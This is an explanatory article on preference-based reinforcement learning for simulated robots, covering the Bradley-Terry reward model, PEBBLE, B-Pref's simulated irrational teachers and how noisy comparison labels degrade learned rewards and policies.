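# Preference-based reinforcement learning with noisy labels from simulated irrational teachers

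## How a controller learns from comparisons of its behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as the software that moves a robot's joints, using judgements of which of two clips of its behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that scores every moment of behaviour, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Someone who cannot write the formula can often watch two short clips and pick the better one. The method collects these choices, fits a scoring function to them and trains the controller to score well on it.

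People comparing two clips of a controller's behaviour sometimes pick the wrong one. To measure the effect of these mistakes, researchers usually replace the person with a program that has access to the task's true score and makes controlled errors. The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the training procedure uses answers.

### States, actions and rewards

Training takes place in a physics simulator that advances in small time steps. At each step t, the controller receives a state s_t, a list of numbers such as joint positions and velocities, and responds with an action a_t, a list of motor commands. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated Walker, a two-legged figure confined to a plane. Its state has 18 numbers and its action has six, each between −1 and 1. The policy π(a|s), here a neural network, turns a state into a probability distribution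 over actions.

A reward r(s, a) is a number that measures how good one step is. For the Cheetah, a running figure in the same suite, the reward is forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, limited to the range 0 to 1, so running at 4 metres per second earns 0.4 per step. This built-in formula is the ground-truth reward, which the controller never receives in preference-based learning.

The rewards for good behaviour often come late, so reinforcement learning maximises the return, a sum of future rewards in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. With the common choice γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Most of the relevant algorithms train a second network to estimate it, so they can use the estimate to improve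 the policy without waiting for the episode to end.

### From one comparison to a reward

A segment σ is a run of H consecutive state-action pairs, where H is often 50. The teacher, a person or a program, sees two segments σ⁰ and σ¹ and returns a preference label y, which is (1, 0) if σ⁰ is better, (0, 1) if σ¹ is better, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equally good. A teacher may also decline to compare two segments, and that comparison is then left out of the data.

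The reward model r̂ is a neural network that outputs a predicted reward for each state-action pair. To connect these step-by-step predictions with labels on whole segments, the standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons from 1952. It adds up the predicted rewards in each segment and turns the two sums into a probability:

$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}$$

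Only the difference between the sums matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. The cross-entropy loss then measures how badly the prediction fits the label:

$$L = -\,y(0)\,\ln P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] \;-\; y(1)\,\ln P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]$$

Suppose each segment has three steps, and the reward model outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for σ⁰, which sum to 1, and 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for σ¹, which sum to 0. The predicted probability that σ⁰ is better is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73. If the teacher answers (1, 0), the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the teacher answers (0, 1), it is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and for a tie, it is the average of the two, 0.81. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all the labels so far. The answer (1, 0) pushes the predicted rewards in σ⁰ up and those in σ¹ down.

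A single label does not show which steps made a segment better. The loss pushes on every step's prediction equally, so identifying the steps responsible requires many comparisons of different segments. Labels also do not determine the overall level of the reward, because adding a constant to every prediction does not change the probabilities.

The predicted probabilities quickly become extreme as segments get longer. An average difference of 0.1 per step adds up to 5 over 50 steps, which gives a predicted probability of 0.993. A label that contradicts this prediction adds about 5.0 to the loss, while one that agrees adds 0.007. Christiano and colleagues thought such confidence unrealistic because a human rater has some constant chance of error, even on obvious comparisons. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, which changes the prediction from P to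 0.9P + 0.05 and keeps it between 0.05 and 0.95. Half of the random answers are correct by chance, so the assumption amounts to a 5% error rate on obvious pairs. It also caps the loss from any single label at −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

The 10% figure is a fixed guess, the same for every pair and rater. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) later softened the labels to 0.9y + 0.05 instead of changing the prediction. This discourages extreme predictions but does not cap the loss, and they found only marginal gains when training on partly corrupted labels.

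### The training loop

Neither the policy nor the reward model can be finished before the other, so training alternates between them:

1. The policy controls the robot for a while, and the program stores the resulting states and actions.
2. The program cuts segments out of this stored behaviour and chooses pairs to show.
3. The teacher labels each pair, and the labels join those from earlier rounds.
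4. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output in place of the missing ground-truth reward.
6. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they tried the simpler approach of collecting all the labels at the start. As the policy improves, it reaches states that the early clips never showed, where the reward model has learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, a controller trained with only early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Fresh labels on the policy's current behaviour correct this kind of error.

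The loop needs labels for only a small share of the controller's behaviour. In the same experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the controller's interactions with its environment, and 700 human comparisons of one- to two-second clips were nearly enough to match training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. The experiments used comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

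### PEBBLE

Most later methods for coping with wrong labels start from one version of this loop, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021). *PEBBLE* aims to get more learning from each label by changing both what happens before the first question and how the policy trains.

A policy with random initial weights produces incoherent movement. Two clips of a robot twitching on the floor give the teacher little to choose between, so the first batch of labels is largely wasted. PEBBLE begins with a phase of exploration, 10,000 steps in the original experiments, in which there are no labels and the controller earns a reward for novelty:

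$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here s_t^k is the k-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states in memory. A state at distance 2 from that neighbour earns a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and one at distance 0.1 earns about −2.3. The program also rescales these values by a running estimate of their spread. Maximising this reward leads the robot to visit a wide range of states, so the first clips are varied enough to be worth comparing. The policy and the stored behaviour carry over into the next phase, but the Q-function starts afresh. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for learning from noisy labels, links this fresh start to a drop in performance at the changeover.

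For the policy, PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*. The actor is the policy and the critic is the Q-function. SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping the choice of action random:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\right]$$

The temperature α sets the weight of the entropy bonus, which keeps the controller trying different actions. At each update, the critic moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with high Q-values.

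SAC is an off-policy algorithm, which means it learns from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, whichever earlier policy produced them. On-policy algorithms need new behaviour for every update and so use far more of it. Christiano and colleagues had nevertheless used on-policy algorithms, because the reward model keeps changing and a replay buffer fills up with rewards from outdated versions of it. PEBBLE solves this by recomputing the reward of every transition in the buffer after each update of the reward model. This makes even the behaviour from the exploration phase usable for the task. On Quadruped-walk, a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved performance significantly and that exploration added a further gain. The drawback with noisy labels is that an error in the reward model now spreads to the rewards of all stored transitions.

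The reward model in PEBBLE is an ensemble of three networks that share the same design and output values between −1 and 1. Averaging their outputs makes the learned reward more stable, and the differences between them help to decide which pairs the teacher should label. In disagreement sampling, the program draws a large batch of random pairs, has each network predict the preference, and sends the teacher the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance. If the networks put the probability that σ⁰ is better at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.107 and the pair is a strong candidate, whereas predictions of 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55 have a variance of about 0.002.

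PEBBLE instead used entropy sampling by default, which picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half. Disagreement sampling, which Christiano and colleagues had introduced into this setting, became the common choice in later comparisons of algorithms. The B-Pref benchmark and Cheng and colleagues both applied it to every method they compared. The evidence for disagreement sampling is mixed. Both rules beat random selection on Quadruped-walk but not on the easier Walker and Cheetah tasks, and Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling made some tasks worse. In the B-Pref experiments, both rules also selected more pairs with nearly equal true reward. A teacher allowed to call ties did so more often, but the controller still learned more than it did from random pairs.

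Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an on-policy version of the older method on three locomotion tasks, using labels from a program that made no mistakes. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the ground-truth reward on all three tasks. The on-policy method, with up to 2,100 labels, did worse than its own counterpart trained on the ground-truth reward.

### Test tasks, scores and label budgets

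This research often uses two families of simulated tasks. One consists of locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, usually Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the undiscounted return for an episode is between 0 and 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), which describes the suite's later software, a return of 1,000 is usually unattainable, but anything below 800 is clearly sub-optimal.

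The manipulation tasks come from *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), which provides 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm. Those that matter most here are Button Press, Sweep Into (sweeping a ball into a hole) and Hammer (driving a screw into a wall). The score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the task succeeds. Success typically means that the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres. Yu and colleagues preferred this to return because the size of a reward does not directly show whether the robot did the job. Recent work still uses success rate on Meta-World, including *TREND* (2025), which trains three reward networks on labels they select for one another. However, a simulated teacher compares segments by their ground-truth reward rather than by success, so on these tasks the labels and the final score measure slightly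 different things.

Meta-world results are also comparable only if they use the same version of the reward formulas. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that new formulas had replaced the original ones without documentation. The maximum reward per step for picking up and placing an object fell from about 1,200 to 10. One algorithm for learning ten tasks together succeeded 26.2% of the time with the old formulas and 73.6% with the new.

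Manipulation takes many more labels than locomotion:

| Experiments | Labels per run, locomotion | Labels per run, manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE (Lee and colleagues) | 400–1,400 | 2,500–50,000 |
| B-Pref (Lee and colleagues) | 500–2,000 | 10,000–20,000 |
| RIME (Cheng and colleagues) | 500–4,000 | 10,000–80,000 |

The upper figures for RIME apply at high error rates. Cheng and colleagues doubled the label budget on every task once the error rate reached 20%, and they quadrupled it on Hammer at 30%. Their results at low and high error rates therefore do not always come from the same number of labels.

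Programs do most of the labelling because people would take too long to provide this many labels. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison. At that rate, one person would need 17 to 28 hours to provide 20,000 labels, and Cheng and colleagues repeated each of their main experiments ten times for every combination of algorithm, task and error rate.

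## How the simulated teachers produce their answers

A simulated teacher is a program that answers comparisons almost instantly, computing its labels from the ground-truth reward. Researchers can then use the same reward to score the trained policy. With a human teacher, they cannot look up the reward function, so they have no direct way to measure how well the controller learned it. Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark around simulated teachers for this reason. Simulated teachers also let researchers repeat an experiment with only one thing changed, such as the share of wrong answers, which they cannot control precisely in people.

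Earlier experiments, including those with PEBBLE, used programs as teachers, but these always chose the segment with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic because people are inconsistent, make accidental errors and may remember the end of a segment better than its start. Their algorithm, SimTeacher, has five settings, each of which makes the answers imperfect in one way.

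### The SimTeacher algorithm

SimTeacher takes a pair of segments, σ⁰ and σ¹, with the ground-truth reward of every step. It produces a label as follows:

1. It adds up the rewards in each segment. If even the larger sum is below the skip threshold δ_skip, it returns no label and the pair drops out of the data.
2. If the two sums differ by less than the equal threshold δ_equal, it returns the tie label (0.5, 0.5).
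3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, with a probability that depends on the rationality constant β and the discount γ.
4. With probability ε, it swaps winner and loser before returning the label.

The probability in step 3 is

$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(G^0 - G^1)\right)}, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

With β = 1 and γ = 1, this is the same Bradley–Terry model that the learner uses, but with true rewards in place of predicted ones. The constant β multiplies the difference between the two segments' sums. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always picking the segment with the higher sum. With β = 1 and a difference of 2.2, it picks the better segment 90% of the time. Halving β has the same effect as halving every difference, so the 90% falls to 75%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback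 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives these figures in terms of an equivalent parameter, the temperature 1/β.

Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so β cannot be determined from the labels alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that estimating β for a human labeller requires a separate reward function for calibration. In a simulation the researchers choose β, but Lee and colleagues do not give the learner its value or any other information about the teacher's errors.

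Unlike the discount in reinforcement learning, γ here shrinks rewards near the start of the clip. The last step has a weight of 1, the step before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. With H = 50 and γ = 0.9, the weights add up to (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)/0.1 ≈ 9.95, and those of the last ten steps to (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1 ≈ 6.51. The last ten steps therefore account for about 65% of the weight, and the first half of the clip for less than 7%. On Meta-World, where Lee and colleagues used segments of 25 steps, the last ten have about 70% of the weight.

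The order of the steps matters when several settings are active. The skip and tie checks use plain sums, so the discount has no influence on them, and a pair that ends in a skip or a tie never reaches the random draw or the swap. For all other pairs, the draw and the swap together give σ⁰ as the winner with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,P$$

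With ε = 0.1 this is 0.1 + 0.8P, which always lies between 10% and 90%, however large the difference between the segments.

### The adaptive threshold

Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so a fixed threshold for skips and ties would be strict on one task and meaningless on another. Lee and colleagues instead tie both thresholds to how well the policy currently performs:

$$\delta = \frac{H}{T} \cdot R_{\text{avg}} \cdot 0.1$$

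T is the number of steps in an episode, and R_avg is the current policy's average return. An average segment has a return of (H/T)·R_avg, and the threshold is a tenth of that.

A Walker policy with an average return of 600 over 1,000 steps earns 30 in an average 50-step segment, so δ = 3. The Skip teacher then discards a pair only if both segments earn less than 3, and the Equal teacher calls a tie if their sums differ by less than 3, or 0.06 per step. Early in training, when the average return is perhaps 50, δ is 0.25. The Skip teacher would then label a pair with sums of 2 and 1, but it would discard the same pair once the average return reached 600.

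### One pair, six teachers

One of the six B-Pref teachers, the Oracle, makes no errors. Lee and colleagues made each of the other five by changing a single setting of the Oracle, to isolate the effect of each irrationality. The table shows how the teachers label two short segments, with rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9, 0.9). The first starts well and then fails, and the second does the reverse.

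| Teacher | Settings | Label for the example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | First better |
| Stoc | β = 1 | First better with probability 0.55 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | First better with probability 0.90 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Second better |
| Skip | δ_skip = adaptive threshold | First better |
| Equal | δ_equal = adaptive threshold | Tie |

The rewards in the two segments sum to 2.0 and 1.8, so the Oracle teacher picks the first segment. The Stoc teacher picks the first segment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55, where 0.2 is the difference between the sums. The Mistake teacher starts with the Oracle's choice and reverses it with probability 0.1.

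The Myopic teacher weights the four steps by 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first segment now scores 0.729 + 0.81 = 1.539 and the second 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.71, which reverses the order.

The Skip and Equal teachers' answers depend on the policy's current average return. If it is again 600 over 1,000 steps, an average four-step segment earns 2.4 and the threshold is 0.24. The better segment earns far more than the threshold, so the Skip teacher answers like the Oracle. The two segments' returns differ by 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the Equal teacher labels them as equal. If the average return were 400, the threshold would be 0.16 and the Equal teacher would also pick the first segment.

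Lee and colleagues note that perhaps none of these teachers models a real person exactly, and that several settings are easy to combine. However, the effects of the settings are not independent. A teacher with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 would pick the first segment about 47% of the time. On longer clips, the discount also makes the choice more random because it shrinks the scores. With β = 1 and no discount, a teacher picks the better segment 99.3% of the time if it leads by 0.1 per step over 50 steps. With γ = 0.9, the difference between the scores shrinks from 5 to about 1, and the figure drops to 73%.

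The paper's appendix lists ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the Oracle, but the main text and Lee and colleagues' published code both use ε = 0.1. The code calls the Stoc teacher "Noisy" and uses β = −1 to represent infinite β.

### Where the wrong labels fall

Submitting the example pair many times and taking a majority vote can correct the errors of two of the three teachers that give wrong answers. A majority vote over three answers is right 97% of the time for the Mistake teacher but only 57% of the time for the Stoc teacher, although with enough answers the Stoc teacher's vote would also settle on the right one. The Myopic teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, so voting cannot correct it.

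The Mistake teacher can get any pair wrong, however obvious the right answer is. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives the true reward for Walker-walk. A walker that stands upright without moving earns 1/6 per step, and one that walks at the target speed of 1 metre per second earns 1, so over 50 steps they earn 8.3 and 50. The Mistake teacher prefers the motionless walker in one answer out of ten, whereas the Stoc teacher would practically never do so.

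The Stoc teacher makes its errors on close pairs. If two upright walkers move at 0.90 and 0.95 metres per second, their summed rewards differ by about 2.1 and the Stoc teacher is wrong 11% of the time. The faster walker gains only about 6 centimetres in a 50-step clip, which lasts 1.25 seconds, so the Stoc teacher probably compares walking speeds more accurately than most people would.

Cao and colleagues describe the Stoc teacher as unbiased but noisy on close comparisons, and the Mistake teacher as a source of labels that no reward function can explain. This is because reward differences add up in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that segment A is clearly better than B, and B is clearly better than C. The Mistake teacher picks the better segment in each pair 90% of the time. To match this, a reward model needs a difference of about 2.2 between A and B, and another 2.2 between B and C. The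 difference between A and C is then 4.4, which means the teacher should pick A over C 98.8% of the time, but it still does so only 90% of the time. No set of rewards fits all three pairs. The Stoc teacher's labels cause no such conflict, because the ground-truth reward reproduces their frequencies exactly.

If the error rate were known, a learner could correct for the Mistake teacher by predicting 0.1 + 0.8P instead of P. Christiano and colleagues correct for random answers in the same way. The correction is simple because the flip probability is the same for every pair. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this uniform noise and contrast it with errors that depend on visible features of the clips. They test error rates from 10% to 40%, whereas B-Pref uses only 10%.

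The Myopic teacher is wrong only when a clip gets better or worse partway through, so that its ending misrepresents the whole. If two robots each move steadily, the weights do not change their order and the teacher agrees with the Oracle. For example, a robot that earns 0.9 per step for 40 steps and then stumbles, earning 0.1 per step for the last ten, has a total of 37, against 25 for a robot that earns a steady 0.5. The Myopic teacher scores them at about 3.7 and 5.0 and picks the steady robot. Its errors always favour the clip with the better ending. The reward model cannot copy this rule exactly, because it scores each state and action without information about where in the clip they occurred. The same movement will appear near the end of some clips and near the start of others, so part of the distortion may average out.

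The Skip and Equal teachers never rank the worse segment above the better one. The Skip teacher discards pairs in which both segments are poor. It still labels pairs with one poor segment and one decent segment, so the learner gets some evidence about bad behaviour. The Equal teacher calls a tie when the difference between the segments is small. In the Walker example with a threshold of 3, these ties cover the range in which the Stoc teacher makes most of its errors, since at a difference of 3 it is already right 95% of the time. Labelling such a pair a tie loses a little information but doesn't mislead the learner about the order. Li and colleagues object that non-experts may not recognise that two clips are nearly equal, and may give inconsistent answers where the Equal teacher reliably calls a tie.

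This division matches the main pattern in the B-Pref results, where the algorithms often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers and fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers.

### The Stoc teacher's noise depends on the task

The Mistake teacher has the same error rate on every task because ε is a probability. The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the size of the rewards, because β multiplies a difference measured in reward units. Control-suite rewards never exceed 1 per step, whereas the newer Meta-World formulas give rewards from about 0.1 to 10. McLean and colleagues report that this range worked significantly better than a maximum of 1.

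With β = 1, the Stoc teacher can be moderately unreliable on one task and almost an Oracle on another. If one segment is better than another by 5% of the maximum reward at every step, their summed rewards differ by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on a control-suite task with 50-step segments, and the teacher is wrong 7.6% of the time. On a Meta-World task with 25-step segments, the sums differ by 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, and the teacher is wrong about four times in a million.

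The error rate can also change during training. In Cao and colleagues' Button Press formula, the arm earns at most 2 per step until it comes within 5 centimetres of the button, and up to 8 more after that. Early on, when few attempts get that close, two clips might differ by only 0.05 per step, which makes the Stoc teacher wrong 22% of the time. Once some clips show a successful press and others do not, the differences are much larger and the errors nearly disappear. The rule for choosing pairs also affects the error rate, because disagreement sampling favours close pairs, on which the Stoc teacher is least reliable. Results for this teacher therefore do not correspond to a fixed percentage of wrong labels, and comparing them across tasks gives little evidence of which task is more sensitive to noise.

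One remedy is to set the noise level directly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses simulated labels for imagined trajectories, and the task's reward formula does not directly apply to these. The researchers first fit a reward that reproduces the true ranking of the trajectories. A ranking does not determine the size of the rewards, so they rescale them until the average preference probability over all the evaluation trajectories is 0.9. Using the same procedure in B-Pref would give the Stoc teacher a comparable average error rate on every task, though its errors would still fall mainly on close pairs.

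### Adapting the teachers to good/bad labels

The five irrationalities also apply when the teacher sees one segment at a time. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, which groups users with similar tastes and trains one policy for each group. Each simulated user labels single 50-step segments as good or bad. The user gives each segment a score S between 0 and 1, which is a weighted average of three features, such as stable posture and keeping to a target speed. The error-free label is "good" if S is above 0.5, so this fixed cut-off replaces the second segment.

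Kim and colleagues rewrote each B-Pref setting to fit and chose two noise levels:

| Type of error | What happens to the label | Lower noise | Higher noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | "Good" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(S − 0.5))) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Myopic | S gives more weight to later steps, with discount λ | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.85 |
| Mistake | Flips with probability ε | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
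| Skip | Disappears with probability p | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 |
| Equal | Becomes 0.5 if S is within δ of 0.5 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |

For a segment with S = 0.65, the error-free label is "good". At the lower noise level, the stochastic rule gives this label with probability 0.54, and the mistake rule gives it with probability 0.9. The equal rule keeps the label at the lower level and replaces it with 0.5 at the higher level. The stronger discount raises the weight of the last ten steps from about 65% to 80%.

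PREC's skip rule differs the most from its B-Pref original. B-Pref's Skip teacher discards a pair when both segments are poor, whereas PREC drops labels at random. Random dropping leaves the learner with fewer labels but does not change the mix of behaviour they cover.

Unlike B-Pref's six teachers, PREC also combines the errors. For every label, the program picks one of the five types at random and applies it. Kim and colleagues report that this alters 16% of the labels at the lower level and 28% at the higher one. The types differ greatly in strength. Since S lies between 0 and 1, it is at most 0.5 from the cut-off, so with β = 1 the stochastic rule agrees with the error-free label at most 62% of the time, even for a perfect segment. With β = 0.5 the maximum is 56%. A setting that makes B-Pref's Stoc teacher reliable on all but close pairs therefore makes PREC's stochastic rule nearly random.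 At the lower level, this rule applies to a fifth of the labels and changes between 38% and 50% of them, so it accounts for about 8 to 10 of the 16 percentage points, while flips by the mistake rule account for 2.

The random mixture also weakens the effect of myopia. A simulated user in PREC is short-sighted for only about one label in five, whereas B-Pref's Myopic teacher applies the same bias to every comparison. PREC's noise is therefore a better test of how a method handles mostly random errors than of how it handles a person who is consistently wrong in one direction.

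## What wrong answers do to the reward model and the policy

Labels are scarce in practice, so the reward model can learn errors from the wrong ones, and the policy then trains on those errors. If labels were unlimited, randomly flipped labels would do little harm, because correct answers would still outnumber wrong ones for every pair.

### Why random flips average out

Let P be the reward model's predicted probability that the truly better of two segments wins, which depends on how far that segment's summed predicted reward exceeds the other's. Under the cross-entropy loss, a correct label increases this difference with a gradient of size 1 − P, and a flipped label decreases it with a gradient of size P. When the model is already confident in the correct ordering, the flipped label has a far larger effect. At P = 0.993, one flipped label cancels about 142 correct ones.

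If a fraction ε of the labels for a clear pair are flipped, the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel when (1 − ε)(1 − P) = εP, where P is the predicted probability that the better segment is preferred. The best-fitting prediction is then P = 1 − ε, which falls from 1 to 0.9 at an error rate of 10% and to 0.7 at 30%. Both are above one half, so the reward model still gives the better segment a higher summed reward. However, the difference in summed reward is ln((1 − ε)/ε), which shrinks from 2.2 at 10% to 0.85 at 30% and 0.41 at 40%.

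The learned reward also ranks segments correctly when no reward function can fit all the labels. If the Mistake teacher compares three clearly ranked segments A, B and C equally often and errs 10% of the time, the best-fitting reward function gives a probability of about 0.84 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.96 for A over C. This ranking is correct, although none of the probabilities matches the 0.9 in the labels.

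A more general result dates from 1988, when Angluin and Laird studied classifiers trained on randomly flipped labels. As Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out, a model that is wrong on a fraction R of cases disagrees with the noisy labels on a fraction

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,R$$

The share of noisy labels that a reward model disagrees with rises with R, its error rate on clean labels, whenever the flip rate ε is below one half. The model that is best on clean labels is therefore also the best on noisy ones. Suppose one reward model misorders 5% of pairs and another 15%. They disagree with 14% and 22% of the labels when 10% are flipped, and with 41% and 43% when 40% are flipped.

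The guarantee covers the order of the segments but not the size of the differences between them, which also matters because the policy is trained to maximize the sum of rewards. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), a paper on training language models from preferences, points out that flips change the log-odds the model fits. Flips shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference probability of 0.99 becomes 0.79 and its log-odds fall by about 71%, while a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.56 and its log-odds fall by about 40%.

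Errors whose rate varies from pair to pair also preserve the order if the rate is below one half for every pair. The Myopic teacher does not meet this condition.

### What flips cost when labels are few

To see the cost, count a label for the better segment as +1 and a label for the worse one as −1. With no errors, the average for a clear pair is 1. With flips it is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. The random variation in an average of n labels shrinks only with the square root of n, so matching the precision of clean labels takes about

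$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many. That is 1.6 times at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

The same factor appears in formal results on several learning problems. Diochnos presents a theorem about a learner that chooses the candidate that disagrees least with the labels. With N candidates, a target error e, a permitted failure probability p and a label error rate ε, 2 ln(2N/p) / (e²(1 − 2ε)²) labels are enough. For 1,000 candidates, a target error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, this is about 3,300 labels at a label error rate of 10% and 13,200 at 30%. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which uses pairwise comparisons to infer how a decision-maker weighs different people's interests, has the same factor in its label requirement.

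Knowing the error rate doesn't fully compensate for wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues correct their loss for a known flip rate ε, so that on average it equals the loss on clean labels. Their bound on the remaining error is still 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large as it would be without flips. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, offsetting this increase takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

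With enough data, noise seems to average out in practice. In one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend kept the same mathematical form, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that fully averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

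Robot experiments use far fewer labels, and there the calculation looks optimistic. It implies that going from 10% to 20% errors should take 1.8 times the labels. Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher at several error rates, with a basic label budget and with twice as many. The table gives average returns for the first two tasks and success rates for Button Press, over five runs:

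| Task and basic budget | 10% errors, basic | 20%, basic | 20%, doubled | 30%, basic | 30%, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 500 labels | 749 | 490 | 656 | 230 | 431 |
| Quadruped-walk, 2,000 labels | 292 | 171 | 212 | 125 | 165 |
| Button Press, 10,000 labels | 93.1% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 17.8% | 22.0% |

Doubling the number of labels should have more than made up for the increase in the error rate from 10% to 20%. On Walker-walk it recovered most of the lost performance, and the remaining gap is small enough to be chance, but on Button Press it recovered almost none.

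The calculation leaves out at least two things. It assumes that the learner averages over many labels, but each pair usually gets only one, and a neural network can fit that label even when it is wrong. It also assumes that the comparisons come from a fixed source, but in the training loop a poor reward model produces a poor policy, which then generates the next clips. If the arm rarely reaches the button, most later comparisons will be between two failures, and extra labels on them add little information about pressing it. This would explain why Button Press fares so much worse than Walker-walk, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

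### From reward errors to the policy

The policy uses the learned reward through the Q-function, which adds up future rewards, so small errors can accumulate. Cheng and colleagues bound the accumulation. Let δ be an upper limit on the average absolute difference between the learned and true reward, over the states and actions that the policy encounters. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\left|\,Q_{\text{learned}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{true}}(s,a)\,\right| \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

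The error in a Q-value is at most the reward error at the current step plus γ times the Q-value error at the next step. If the reward error is at most δ per step, the Q-value error is therefore at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.02 per step can become a Q-value error of up to 2.

An error of this size can make the worse of two actions look better, even for a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step and has Q-values around 100. The policy chooses between actions in the same state, and one action lasting a fraction of a second often changes the return by less than 2.

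The bound limits the size of the error but does not measure how much the error harms the policy. If the learned reward is too high by exactly 0.02 at every step, every Q-value is too high by 2 and the ranking of actions does not change. But errors of the same average size can change the policy completely if they favour one action over another. PEBBLE also limits each predicted reward to between −1 and 1, a scale that may differ from the true reward's, so δ can be large even when the model ranks every clip correctly.

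*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already given the same bound with an extra term for the error in estimating the Q-function itself. In that paper, the bound supports a proposal to ask the teacher about the current policy's behaviour, because the reward needs to be accurate in the states this policy visits.

The result depends on the assumption that the reward error is small under the policy's own mix of states and actions, and the proof also treats the next step as coming from the same mix. When training changes the policy, the mix changes too, and the old δ no longer applies. The policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including states and actions whose scores are too high by mistake.

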